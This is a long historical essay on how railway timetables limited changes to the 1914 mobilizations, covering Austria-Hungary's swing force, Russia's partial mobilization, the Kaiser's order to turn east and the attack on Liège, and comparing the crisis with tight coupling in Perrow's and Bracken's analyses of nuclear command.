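Suppose a line can carry 60 trains a day and the planners have scheduled 57. An accident closes it for one day, so 57 trains are late. When the line reopens, it still has to carry the 57 trains due each day, which leaves room for only three late ones. Clearing the backlog takes 57 ÷ 3 = 19 days. If the planners had scheduled 48 trains a day, the line would have room for 12 late ones each day and would clear the backlog in 48 ÷ 12 = 4 days.

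| Trains scheduled (capacity 60) | Free places a day | Days to clear a one-day stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 48 | 12 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 54 | 6 | 9 |
| 57 | 3 | 19 |
| 59 | 1 | 59 |
| 60 | 0 | Never, while the schedule lasts |

Recovery time rises steeply as a line nears capacity. Going from 48 to 57 trains a day adds less than a fifth to the traffic but makes recovery almost five times as long. The Germans, with about 50 trains a day on a line that could take 60, would have needed roughly five days to recover, or fewer if they had also used the four empty hours. The French, with 48 trains on a line that could take 56, would have needed six days.

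Dispatchers can choose which trains are delayed. On the line with 57 trains, if they run everything in the original order, about 1,140 trains are late, but none by more than a day. If they run the new trains on time and fit the old ones into the gaps, only 57 are late, but some by more than two weeks. An army that needs its guns to arrive with its infantry would presumably keep the original order.

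The 19 days also overstate the harm to an army, because delayed trains can use every place in the timetable once the concentration schedule ends. If the stoppage happens with eight days of the programme left, the dispatchers recover 24 of the 57 trains in that time. All 60 daily places are then free, and the other 33 trains follow in about 13 hours. The army is complete roughly half a day late, but until then some units are missing from where their commanders expect them.

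Suppose the staff stops every line at the same moment and restarts them all 24 hours later. No backlog forms, because nobody tries to catch up. Dispatchers use the old timetable with new dates, so each train keeps its place in the order, its distance from the train in front and its time of departure, and the night-time gap stays at night. The army is ready about a day late.

In practice, the delay might be somewhat longer than a day. Trains between stations would first have to reach a place with food for the men and water for the horses, and the depots would fill with reservists. Some of the German corps from Pomerania and Silesia spent up to four days on their trains even without a pause. But an army that had planned to move two million men could probably solve these problems of food and shelter.

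If only one line stops, the corps it carries fall a day behind, while their neighbours arrive on time and find a gap beside them. Most German lines carried two corps at once, and a few carried three. The empty trains also return late for their next loads. Where the line meets others, at a junction or a Rhine bridge, its late trains need slots already assigned to punctual trains. Both staffs had tried to limit this by keeping the main routes independent, and the French flyovers served the same purpose, but neither staff could separate the routes completely. Twenty-eight German corps had to cross the Rhine on 15 bridges, and mobilization trains sometimes crossed the routes of the troop trains.

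A general pause was therefore easier for the railways than a partial one. Redirecting the trains was a separate, harder problem.

### Joffre's ten to twelve miles

If a general pause delayed the railways by only about a day, the generals must have had another reason to fear delay. Marchand, inspector general of the Est railway, explains in *Plans de concentration de 1871 à 1914* (1926) that time was short because each side wanted the initiative. A side that paused would have fallen a day behind only if the other did not pause too.

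Joffre made the best-known attempt to quantify that lead. On 31 July, pressing the French cabinet to call up the reservists, he warned that for each day's delay after German preparations began, France would initially have to abandon "ten to twelve miles" of its territory. Van Evera (1984), who quotes the warning from Joffre's memoirs, dates it to 29 July.

The figure appears to be the distance infantry could march in a day. If the Germans were ready a day earlier, they could advance for a day before the French had assembled, and the French would have to unload their trains that distance further back. The reasoning is coherent but assumes that the Germans could march a day sooner, that nothing would slow them down, and that each further day of delay would lose the French as much ground as the first.

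Joffre's estimate of how much territory France would lose with each day's delay in mobilizing did not allow for the defenses already on the frontier. The six French corps stationed there began moving to their covering positions on 31 July, before general mobilization, and had only short distances to travel. Behind them stood fortifications that General Séré de Rivières had planned in the 1870s so that a much weaker force could hold the enemy while the main armies assembled. In Perrow's terms, the covering corps and the fortifications were a buffer built into the system by design.

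The French staff expected the German active corps to concentrate in 11 days, but the German fighting troops in the west did not finish getting off their trains until 14 August, the thirteenth day. Many then had to march another 50 kilometres or more to their assembly areas. The main French active corps were due around 12 or 13 August. If they had come a day late, they would have arrived at about the time the last German fighting troops were getting off their trains. Much of the German army was also heading for Belgium, where it had to take Liège before it could threaten France.

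Van Evera thinks no country could have gained a head start of more than about two to four days, because governments usually detected signs of each other's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. At Joffre's rate, that head start would have meant a loss of 20 to 48 miles. Van Evera thinks the real loss would have been smaller because defenders had the advantage in 1914, although most generals believed the opposite.

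Some soldiers worried less about delay. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed willing to mobilize two or three days after Russia because Germany would still finish first, though at other times he favoured striking early. France had no such lead over Germany, so Joffre had more reason to worry. He could fairly have warned ministers that delay was dangerous, but he presented a worst case, the loss of ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay, as the expected result.

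A day mattered a great deal to one operation in the German plan, the attack on Liège. Moltke had written before the war that his troops could take the city only by attacking at once, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. Six brigades, still at peacetime strength, went by train to the area around Aachen in the first three days for the attack. A day's pause would have done the railway little harm, but the Belgians could have used it to fortify that ground.

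France never experienced the effects of a day's delay, because it and Germany ordered mobilization about five minutes apart on 1 August. The French government telegraphed its order at 3.55 p.m., according to the Musée du Génie, a military museum in Angers. Germany issued its order at 5 p.m., which was 4 p.m. in France.

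## Halting or redirecting part of a mobilization

Pausing every line at once would have delayed an army by about a day. But in the July 1914 crisis, leaders wanted changes that were harder to make. Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, wanted to turn an army around after its first trains had left. The Tsar wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary but not Germany. The Kaiser wanted to send his army east, although the only timetable was for a deployment in the west. In each capital, senior officers answered that the change would throw the whole mobilization into confusion.

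The Austro-Hungarian answer is the easiest to check, because the railway section kept a log and historians have compared it with the timetables.

### The swing force

Norman Stone's *V. Moltke-Conrad* (1966) gives the strengths of Austria-Hungary's three groups in July 1914.

| Group | Where it would go | Infantry divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Force against Russia (First, Third and Fourth Armies) | Galicia | 28½ |
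| Swing force (Second Army) | Serbia if Russia stayed out, Galicia if Russia came in | 12 |
| Force against Serbia (Fifth and Sixth Armies) | The Serbian border | 8 |

The railway planners had to make it possible to move each group separately. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, in a war with Russia the force against Russia would travel to Galicia first and the swing force would follow, which gave Conrad time to decide where he wanted the swing force. But it would then reach Galicia only between the 21st and 25th days of mobilization, about a week after the others. The quickest plan would have moved the swing corps first. According to a second article on the site, they were based far from Galicia, in places such as Budapest and Prague, but on good lines, while most of the other corps were already closer to the front.

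The plans also allowed the staff to redirect the swing force after it had started for Serbia. Conrad told the Emperor in April 1914 that the switch was best made before the fifth day of mobilization and had to be made before the sixteenth. Richard Lein, in a chapter of the collection *1914*, writes that the railway section had assured Conrad it could switch plans at any time in the first fifteen days without delay. Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, says instead that the section had doubts and Conrad ignored them. A staff paper of December 1913, which Stone found in the Vienna archives, confirmed the existing arrangements for a switch, so any doubts had not changed the official position. According to Lein, neither Conrad nor the railway section had considered that they might have to carry out two of the plans at once.

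In the spring, Conrad had also decided to unload the armies in Galicia further back, along the rivers San and Dniester. Alfred Redl, a staff officer, had sold parts of the mobilization plans to Russia, and Russian mobilization was getting faster. The railway section did not have time to work all of the new plan into the wartime timetable. Some of the new stations had platforms too short for the standard train of fifty wagons, so crews would have to shunt the train back and forth to unload it.

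### Conrad's question to Straub

On 25 July Austria-Hungary ordered the force against Serbia and the swing force to mobilize, with 28 July as the first day and 1 August as the fifth.

Conrad had plenty of warning about Russia. On 29 July he wrote to the Emperor that war with the great powers was likely within a day or two. On 30 July he told Colonel Johann Straub, the head of the railway section, that the rest of the army would have to mobilize against Russia. The plan for that case sent the swing force to Galicia, but Conrad wanted it to continue to Serbia while the rest of the army went to Galicia. Straub said this would be extremely difficult, since "none of the prepared variants covered this new case", but that he would try if he had a few days. Vienna therefore announced general mobilization on 31 July and made 4 August its first day. According to Weapons and Warfare, men who eagerly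 reported to their units before then had to leave.

On 31 July the Germans found out what Conrad was doing. Moltke protested several times, and the Kaiser telegraphed the Emperor that Austria-Hungary must not split its forces. That evening Conrad called Straub back and asked what would happen if the swing force went to Galicia after all. Straub answered that it would mean a catastrophe and that the railways could not do it, and he recorded this in the log. The next day he added that he could not take responsibility for it under any circumstances.

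Conrad had asked on the fourth day of mobilization, inside the limit that he had given the Emperor in April.

Straub and his colleagues gave several reasons, at the time and later. Countermanding the orders would swamp the telegraph lines. Trains were already running south, and turning them back in the middle of another mobilization would cause chaos. If they redirected only the troops still waiting to leave, one regiment of a brigade might arrive in Serbia while another was on its way to Galicia. The swing force was last in the queue for Galicia, so it would gain nothing by turning round early. The men had also left to flowers and brass bands, and the railway officers explained that they "feared moral, political and disciplinary damage" if the men were brought home. This fear had some basis. Austria-Hungary had mobilized in 1912 and then stood down, and Conrad claimed that the army was still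 so bitter about it that he could order another mobilization only if war was certain.

### How much of the plan Straub could have changed

Few troops had left by the time Conrad asked. *The First World War* counts 31 trains towards the Balkans on 30 July and 42 on 31 July, 73 in all, while Weapons and Warfare gives 132 by late that evening. Rauchensteiner equates the 73 trains with roughly four divisions, which looks too high. A German corps of two divisions needed about 140 trains, so 73 would carry about one division and 132 about two. Stone goes through the log unit by unit and finds mostly advance parties, perhaps 15,000 men, which is also about one division. At least ten of the swing force's twelve divisions were therefore still at their depots.

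The lines to Galicia were also almost empty. General Béla von Lengyel, whose 1964 article Stone quotes, worked out that the force against Russia would not start boarding trains until 7 August, and that parts of it would not board until 11 August. The swing force had started mobilizing a week earlier and could have used the same tracks in the meantime. Stone calls this argument unanswerable. The swing force's infantry was ready quickly and its artillery was due to be ready by about 3 August, before the other force needed the lines.

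Lengyel's argument also shows that an early turn could have gained time. Weapons and Warfare accepts the view that it would have gained nothing, which is true if the swing force stays at the back of the timetable. But the planners had put it there so that Conrad could delay his decision, and he had now decided. Rauchensteiner thinks going directly would have brought the troops into action at least a week sooner. The railway officers would have had to write a new timetable in a few days. That is hard, but Straub's office improvised one just as quickly between 30 July and 4 August, to send the swing force to Serbia and everyone else to Galicia.

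Straub even redirected some of the troops, sending the Graz corps and parts of the corps from Leitmeritz, in northern Bohemia, straight to Galicia, according to *The First World War*. The Graz corps had originally belonged to the force against Russia, but its diversion still shows that Straub could change one part of the movement without the rest collapsing.

Some of his caution had a physical basis. Most wagons had no continuous brakes (brakes that the driver can apply along the whole train), and *The First World War* puts the safe speed at about 25 kilometres an hour. The timetable was slower than that, at 18 kilometres an hour on double track and 11 on single, with six hours of stops a day, according to the second Weapons and Warfare article. The planners also ran trains of about fifty wagons on the main line north from Vienna, which usually took trains of a hundred. According to a further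 account on Weapons and Warfare, they claimed to have over 11,000 transports to handle, but fewer than 2,000 were troop movements to the Russian front, and the rest were mostly returning empty trains and local traffic. One army headquarters took five days to travel from Bratislava to Sambor, in Galicia. Staff officers who planned like this may have sincerely believed that the system was close to breaking down.

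Stone, less charitably, suspects that some officers were so keen to see Serbia destroyed that they arranged the technical details to suit. His evidence is thin. It is a log entry from 29 July, in which Straub and two colleagues discussed the Russian mobilization and noted that they all agreed, without saying on what. Conrad's own wishes are much better documented. He had wanted to crush Serbia for years, and the Emperor wanted it too. On 31 July, two days after predicting a European war, Conrad told Moltke that Russia might only be making threats. Rauchensteiner concludes that Conrad used Straub's answer to go on with the war he preferred. Straub, however, had warned on 30 July against splitting the army, and he refused a day later partly because he did not want to abandon the plan that Conrad had just made him write.

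After the war, Conrad and the railway officers wrote much of the history themselves. The familiar account, in which railway constraints overrode Conrad's wishes, comes mostly from them. Major Emil Ratzenhofer, Straub's deputy, defended the decisions in a series of articles and in a standard volume on wartime transport, while several of his critics left their objections in unpublished manuscripts. Tunstall (1996), in *The Habsburg Command Conspiracy*, calls the resulting history a falsification.

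### To the Danube and back

The Second Army's staff reached Petrovaradin, on the Danube north of Serbia, on 1 August. Conrad now wanted the army to wait there for about ten days, make threatening movements along the river, and leave for Galicia from 18 August, when the railway lines would be clear. Oskar Potiorek, who commanded the forces against Serbia, learned of this only on 6 August.

The commanders could not resist using part of the Second Army against Serbia while it waited to leave for Galicia. Potiorek invaded Serbia in mid-August, ran into trouble and asked for help. Conrad gave him the Prague corps, which never went to Galicia as part of the Second Army, and the fighting drew in the Budapest corps as well. Two other corps left on time, but the Budapest corps started only on 24 August and arrived in the first week of September.

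They also arrived in the wrong place. Lein explains that Conrad's latest plan needed the Second Army on the left wing, for the attack into Russian Poland, but the old timetable delivered it to the right. There it joined the battle piecemeal, next to the Third Army near Lemberg (now Lviv). Until 28 August Conrad had only 31 infantry divisions in Galicia, instead of the 40 he had counted on. The Russians beat the Third Army in the last days of August, and on 11 September Conrad ordered a general retreat. In less than a month, the armies facing Russia lost about 350,000 men killed, wounded or captured. In *The Austro-Hungarian Army and the First World War*, a later book, Tunstall blames Conrad's planning and his late changes to it for the near-total destruction of the pre-war army.

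The detour only partly explains this. The Russians would have outnumbered the Austro-Hungarians anyway, and Austro-Hungarian infantry repeatedly attacked prepared positions without covering fire. Conrad had also returned to an offensive plan on 31 July, too late to move the unloading stations forward again, so troops got off their trains on the San and walked up to a hundred miles that they could have covered by rail.

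Weapons and Warfare argues that the postponement to 4 August did more harm than the detour. That seems right, because the detour delayed part of one army, while the postponement delayed the entire force against Russia. Austria-Hungary lost those days because Straub needed them to write a timetable for a combination that nobody had planned.

### Russia's partial mobilization

On 24 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, suggested mobilizing only the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. This would threaten Austria-Hungary but, he hoped, not Germany. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been in the job for only a few months, agreed that it could be done. His specialists were horrified, and over the next few days they convinced him that a partial mobilization would wreck any general mobilization that had to follow.

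Warsaw posed a real difficulty for the Russian officers because the district bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Mobilizing it would alarm Germany, but leaving it out would open a large gap in the front against Austria-Hungary. The officers also said that the call-up of reservists and the allocation of trains crossed district boundaries, so mobilizing only some districts would use up men and wagons that the general schedule had assigned elsewhere. Both variants of Russia's schedule were for general mobilization, and neither covered a war with Austria-Hungary alone.

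The generals mixed this technical argument with a strategic one. They said that if Germany joined in after Russia had called up its thirteen corps against Austria-Hungary, Russia could not defend Poland. That might have been a good reason to refuse, but the risk of being caught half-ready would have existed even with perfect railways. Sazonov, a civilian, was in no position to separate the two arguments.

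The Russian army had seriously considered a partial mobilization in November 1912, during the First Balkan War. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, wanted to mobilize the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district against Austria-Hungary. According to the memoirs of the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, the plan was stopped by the political objection that Germany would respond.

Russia switched from general to partial mobilization for less than a day. The Tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July. That evening, while the officer responsible waited in the St Petersburg telegraph office for the clerks to send the order, the Tsar received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser. He telephoned to cancel the order and replaced it with one for partial mobilization, which went out around midnight. On the afternoon of 30 July, Sazonov persuaded him to reinstate general mobilization,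 and new telegrams set 31 July as its first day.

The Tsar's cancellation was easy because no reservist had yet received the order, so it proves little about stopping an army that is already moving by train. The generals evidently thought that he could, and might, cancel the next order too. Yanushkevich asked Sazonov to telephone as soon as the Tsar agreed to mobilize, and said that he would then smash his own telephone and make himself impossible to find.

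The short partial mobilization also did not visibly damage the general one. Russia's 1912 plan called for 36½ infantry divisions facing Austria-Hungary on the 25th day and 40½ on the 30th. Weapons and Warfare reports that Russia had 35 there on the 18th day and 45 on the 30th. A partial mobilization lasting a week would have been a much harsher test, because thousands of trains would have been in the wrong places. The staff's warning to Sazonov that the two kinds of mobilization were incompatible may have been correct for that case, but the two were still compatible after one day.

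### The Kaiser's order to turn east

The Kaiser signed the order for German general mobilization late in the afternoon of 1 August. The text, published as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* on German History in Documents and Images, directs the army and navy to prepare for war according to their mobilization plans, with 2 August as the first day of mobilization. The enemy and the front were specified in those plans, not in the order.

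Soon afterwards the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that they would march the whole army east. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, that the existing plan had taken a year of hard work, and that changing it now would leave a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the victor of 1870, would have given him a different answer. As a compromise, they agreed that the army would concentrate in the west as planned and that part of it could go east afterwards.

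The Kaiser did stop one movement. The 16th Division was about to enter Luxembourg to seize the railways there, and he bypassed Moltke to have it ordered to halt. A small party had already crossed the border and taken a station, but it withdrew when more soldiers drove up and told it to come back. Moltke was in despair and would not sign the written confirmation. Late that night, a telegram from King George V showed that the offer from London had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next morning.

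A halt order reached the German army's foremost troops within a few hours, on the flank where its plan was most time-critical. The halt delayed Germany by half a day at most.

Turning the army east was a far larger request. In a 1925 book, General von Staab, a railway specialist of the General Staff, tried to show that it could have been done. He calculated that if the railway officers had received the order on 1 August, they could have put four of the seven western armies on the eastern front by 15 August, roughly as fast as the real concentration, and left three to defend the west. No one ever tested his timetable with actual trains, and he had years to work it out, while the officers of 1914 would have had days. He was also defending the reputation of the railway service, which Moltke had insulted in his answer.

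But the timing was better than Moltke made it sound. On the evening of 1 August, nearly all the reservists were still at home. They would make the same journeys to the same depots whichever way the army went next, and the military timetable did not replace the civilian one until the third day of mobilization. Only the concentration plan needed rewriting, and the concentration had barely begun except for the brigades bound for Liège. An eastern deployment plan had existed until April 1913, so the railway section's papers on it were sixteen months out of date. An army deployed using those papers would probably have been late and badly supplied in places, but it would not have been a mob.

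Moltke himself had stopped work on that eastern plan. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, judges that the lack of an alternative significantly reduced Germany's political and military options at the end of July. She also finds that he had pressed for years for Germany to go to war before its chances got worse, which makes him a poor witness on whether it could have changed course. The well-known dialogue with the Kaiser comes mainly from Moltke's account, which his widow published in 1922 in an edition that Mombauer calls "thoroughly unreliable". The exact words are therefore somewhat suspect, though other people in the room also recorded the quarrel.

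Moltke had one solid argument that did not depend on trains. France was mobilizing, and if Germany sent most of its army east because of a telegram that turned out to be wrong, the French could attack a thinly held frontier. The telegram was in fact wrong. Moltke could have made a sound case that evening that the move was too dangerous, but he said that it was impossible.

### Four kinds of obstacle

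Officers called a change "impossible" when the railways could not physically carry it out, when they could do so but with drawbacks, when nobody had planned for it, or when the speaker did not want it. The last category overlaps with the others, because an officer who dislikes a change may still be right about the practical obstacles. The table uses it where there is good evidence that the person giving the technical advice, or the person relying on it, opposed the change for other reasons.

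| Obstacle | Kind | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Few lines connected the Serbian front with Galicia | Physically impossible to move a whole army across quickly | Railways |
| Most Austro-Hungarian wagons lacked continuous brakes | Physically impossible to run troop trains safely at high speed | Railways |
| Some of the swing force had already left for Serbia | Possible at a cost: split brigades, crowded stations, embarrassment | Conrad's orders of 25–31 July |
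| The swing force was last in the queue for Galicia | Possible but unplanned; also suited Conrad | Planning |
| The swing force was to go to Serbia while the rest went to Galicia | Possible but unplanned; cost several days | Planning |
| Russia had no schedule for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone | Possible but unplanned; the generals also opposed it on strategic grounds | Planning |
| German troops were already entering Luxembourg | Possible at a small cost | Planning |
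| Germany had no current plan for a main deployment in the east | Possible but unplanned; Moltke also opposed it | Planning |

The two physical limits shaped what a staff could plan, but neither would have stopped Conrad, the Tsar or the Kaiser from getting most of what they asked for. The shortage of rail lines between Serbia and Galicia was a reason to redirect the swing force early, before it had to use them.

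The railways contributed somewhat to the other obstacles, because a military timetable took a long time to write. Officers had to fit thousands of trains together by hand, and an untested timetable could fail in ways they would discover only when two trains needed the same platform. A missing plan therefore mattered much more in 1914 than it would have for an army on foot. In Perrow's terms, the general staffs could use substitutes only if somebody had prepared them in advance. Preparing them was a choice, and it cost fairly little compared with an army.

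Preparing alternatives did not guarantee, however, that a commander would use them well. Austria-Hungary had done more than Germany to keep its options open, but this slowed its deployment. The last units of the swing force were due in Galicia on the 24th day of mobilization, while the Russians expected their enemy to be ready by the 15th. The one time Austria-Hungary needed that flexibility, Conrad ordered a combination that its plans did not include.

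## How each state's preparations set off the others'

Within one country, staff officers could usually see how one part of a mobilization affected another, because they had written the timetable. Straub may have exaggerated the difficulties, but he knew which trains a change would disturb. Nobody could see this across several countries, because each general staff kept its plans secret. If the mobilizations of 1914 were interactively complex in Perrow's sense, with parts that affected one another in unplanned and hidden ways, the complexity was mainly between states.

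### Bracken's interlocking alerts

The fullest case for this view comes from the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. He argues that European governments spent the decade before the war building alerts and mobilization plans that interlocked. The assassination in Sarajevo did not set them off. The decision to mobilize did, because it released thousands of orders, and each country's alert reinforced the others. Bracken compares the alerts to ratchets, which turn only one way: they moved Europe step by step towards war and could not move it back. The politicians lost control even though "everything functioned the way it was supposed to". (Whether Perrow's theory can count such a case as an accident is a separate problem.)

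Bracken was mainly concerned with nuclear war. In his 1983 book, *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, he wrote that the greatest change in nuclear forces in twenty years was a shift from loose to tight coupling. He meant that the superpowers had connected their warning systems closely to their weapons, so that a signal from a radar or satellite could quickly put bombers and missile crews on alert. Each side's sensors could also detect changes in the other side's forces. Soviet commanders would learn of an American alert almost at once and take precautions, which would look like a threat in Washington. Bracken thought that the two arsenals had in some respects become a single system, and that Europe's armies had reinforced one another's alerts in the same way in 1914, only more slowly.

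He used two false alerts to show how far a small fault could spread. In 1979 an operator's mistake sent out a message that the United States was under nuclear attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile and submarine bases went on higher alert. In 1980 the 46-cent chip that Perrow also wrote about caused a similar message. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers and the president's emergency aircraft for take-off, and the Pacific commander's flying command post left its base in Hawaii.

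Bracken thought a faulty chip was unlikely to start a war by itself. American commanders dealt safely with about fifteen hundred false alarms between 1979 and 1982, and he thought layers of checks had made war from a single error less likely than it had been 25 years earlier. He worried more about several errors at once during a crisis, when governments had removed some of the checks by putting their forces on alert. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American command in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. Because the reports arrived together, officers took them as parts of one attack. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down,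 and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

The American general William Odom also made the comparison with 1914. He wrote the final draft of a presidential directive on nuclear strategy under Jimmy Carter, and he had been reading a history of the July Crisis. He told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that the existing war plan let a president either launch 70 to 80 percent of the country's nuclear megatonnage or do nothing. The directive added more prepared options. Germany had reduced its own options in 1913, when Moltke dropped the eastern deployment.

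One of Bracken's examples does not fit the ratchet. In April 1978 two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft, partly so that the Soviets would notice, and the submarines soon went back to their usual stations. Both sides reacted, and the tension fell. Bracken would reasonably say that this was possible only because neither side was on high alert to begin with. But even at the height of the July Crisis, there were reversals that a ratchet would not have allowed. The Tsar withdrew a mobilization order and the Kaiser stopped a division at the Luxembourg border, though neither reversal lasted a full day.

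Bracken's book appeared a year before *Normal Accidents*, so he did not take the term "tight coupling" from there, but Perrow had already written of tightly coupled systems in his 1981 article on Three Mile Island. Bracken's later essay gives no origin for the phrase. Its discussion of the dangers of coupling cites a paper on control theory, the engineering of regulating machines and processes, so he may have picked up the word from engineers.

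Perrow and Bracken also meant somewhat different things by tight coupling. Perrow meant mainly a lack of time and slack. Bracken included the idea that "everything affects everything else", which Perrow would have put under complexity.

### What each government saw

The table shows the main links from the first preparations to the Belgian border. The detection times come from Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), and the Belgian entry comes from *August 3, 1914*, a detailed account of the German attack on Liège.

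| What one government did | What its rival detected | How the rival read it | What the rival did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary mobilized against Serbia from 25 July | Russia learned of it openly | Austria-Hungary might prepare against Russia too, unnoticed | Ordered partial mobilization on 29 July |
| Russia ordered preparatory measures between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3.26 a.m. on 26 July | Germany had its first reports early on 26 July | By 4 p.m. on 27 July, German intelligence was sure that preparations for mobilization had begun | Warned Russia; Moltke pressed for mobilization |
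| Germany warned on 29 July that it would mobilize if Russia mobilized even partially | Germany told Russia directly | Germany might already be calling up reservists in secret | Ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July |
| Russia began general mobilization | Rumours reached Berlin late on 30 July, and reliable confirmation at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July | Germany was losing the lead that its plan required | Declared the "danger of war" at 1 p.m., then sent ultimatums to Russia and France |
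| Germany assembled troops near Aachen on 2–3 August | Belgium had news of the preparations | An attack was coming | Blew up bridges and railway tunnels from 10 p.m. on 3 August |

The German army watched Russia partly through "tension travellers", agents it sent across the border when relations were tense. One of them in Russia was an executive of a London company, according to Ulrich Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976). On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to assess the incoming reports. In its first summary, on 27 July, the board wrongly assumed that Russia had already ordered mobilization in the Kiev and Odessa districts. The error came mainly from the German military attaché in St Petersburg, and the attaché of France, Russia's ally, reported the same thing to Paris. Chronologies that still date the partial mobilization to 26 July may stem from the same mistake.

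The French misread Germany in the other direction, taking a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. On 21 July the French ambassador in Berlin, Jules Cambon, warned that the Germans could take preliminary measures without alarming the public, but for some reason his telegram did not reach Paris until 28 July. Joffre concluded that Germany had been preparing for at least a week and that his own intelligence service had missed it. He had also read a German planning document that spoke of "quiet measures" before mobilization. Yet German leaders apparently did not believe that any great power could mobilize in secret, and the preliminary steps they announced to France came on 29 July. France was itself trying to hide precautions it had been taking since 25 July, and the Germans had noticed little of them by the 28th.

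Russia and Germany each suspected the other of negotiating to buy time for military preparations, a tactic Russia had itself planned to use. A Russian document of November 1912 recommended clever negotiations to "lull to sleep" the enemy's fears while the army got ready. On 29 July 1914, Russian officials wondered whether German diplomacy was meant to lull them to sleep and delay their mobilization. The same day, Sazonov solemnly assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, which was untrue. On 30 July, the French advised the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them.

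Sazonov wanted to keep even the general mobilization as quiet as possible, but the army could not call up millions of reservists in secret. On the morning of 31 July the German ambassador brought one of the red call-up posters to the Russian foreign ministry, astonishing the people there. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera quotes, thinks that Sazonov had not realized the order would be public, and that he might have been slower to support it if he had.

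Russia's early preparations alarmed Berlin because each day Russia gained left Germany less time to defeat France. In a memorandum dated 29 July (published by German History in Documents and Images as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*), Moltke pressed Bethmann to mobilize against Russia, accepting that France would probably enter the war, and complained that the military situation was getting worse every day.

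Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, uses such evidence to argue that the German generals were responding to real Russian preparations. The political scientist Dale Copeland objects in the same forum that the order of events matters little, because Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement and Russia and France mobilized only when they saw war coming. Both could be partly right, since Moltke seems to have wanted a war and also to have been frightened by Russia's head start.

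This matches two of Perrow's marks of complexity, indirect information and feedback loops. It is less clear that the participants failed to foresee the interaction. As Trachtenberg points out, the Russians would have had no reason to hide their preparatory measures if they had thought them harmless, and they hoped that the head start would spoil the German plan. They knew that Germany might react, but they could not know how little time a German mobilization would leave for talking.

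### The surprise attack on Liège

The forts at Liège and Namur controlled the road and rail routes along the Meuse valley, as the University of Liège explains, and Schlieffen had meant to avoid them by marching through the Netherlands. According to Mombauer's chapter *The Moltke Plan*, Moltke decided to spare the Netherlands to keep trade open in a long war, which left some 600,000 men of the First and Second Armies to squeeze into Belgium through a gap a few kilometres wide, with Liège in the way. So he decided to seize the city in a surprise attack at the start of the war.

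A precaution for a long war thus made the start of the war much faster. Protecting Germany's trade route and managing the first days of its mobilization were separate problems, and only someone who knew the deployment plan could have seen that solving the first had limited the army's options in the second. This is close to what Perrow meant by an unplanned interaction, although Moltke, unlike the negotiators, knew of the connection and accepted it.

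Mombauer cites the papers of Gerhard Tappen, a General Staff officer, to show that the plan for the attack already existed in 1910, though some accounts date it to 1911 or 1912. *August 3, 1914* reports that only the General Staff knew of it and that the officers took particular care to keep it from the Kaiser, who gossiped. Many of the troops who were to carry out the attack would not be told until they had to know.

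The general direction of the German advance was much less secret. In December 1912 Moltke told Bethmann in a memorandum that an attack on France would require violating Belgian neutrality. In November 1913 he even pressed King Albert of Belgium to let the German army through, which only made the king more determined to resist. But the memorandum, as Mombauer quotes it, explained the route and why it was necessary without mentioning an assault within days of mobilization. It is uncertain when Bethmann learned of the planned assault. If he knew only what was in the memorandum, he could have expected about two weeks between the mobilization order and the first battle, and he would have had good reason to think that diplomats could use that time.

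Foreign governments knew even less. The Russian ministers who ordered general mobilization on 30 July may have expected Germany to mobilize in reply, but they could not have known that German troops would then have to be in Belgium by about the third day. The German General Staff kept this secret on purpose. The manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor also failed to pass on what others needed to know, but did so through confusion.

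General Otto von Emmich commanded the attack. His units were at about half their wartime strength. On the afternoon of 3 August he forbade anyone to cross the border without a written order and allowed the advance to start at nine the next morning.

The Belgians had already noticed Emmich's force gathering around Aachen, and they began their demolitions that night, before any of it had crossed the border. Their dynamite was old and had lost much of its strength, so the bridge at Visé fell only at four in the morning, after a second attempt. They also blocked the double-track railway from Aachen to Verviers, the most important line in the area. In Hergenrath, near the border, a newly arrived German battalion turned out in the night because it expected a Belgian attack. Its men heard distant explosions and only later realized that the Belgians had been blowing up the bridges.

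Mombauer's conclusion that the early marches into Luxembourg and Liège made a last-minute peace impossible is slightly too strong. Emmich's troops were waiting for a written order, and the Kaiser could have held them back as he had held back the division bound for Luxembourg. But the main advance depended on taking Liège, and each day of waiting would have made that less likely, because the Belgians were reinforcing the garrison and destroying the crossings. Moltke would have objected again that the plan could not be changed, with a better case than before.

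### Physical dependence, reaction and alliance

Writers who call the whole crisis a tightly coupled system often treat three different links as one. The New York Review of Books, for instance, calls it "not far-fetched" to say that the railways carried Europe into war. That is true only if "the railways" includes everything that connected a train in Russia with a train in Germany.

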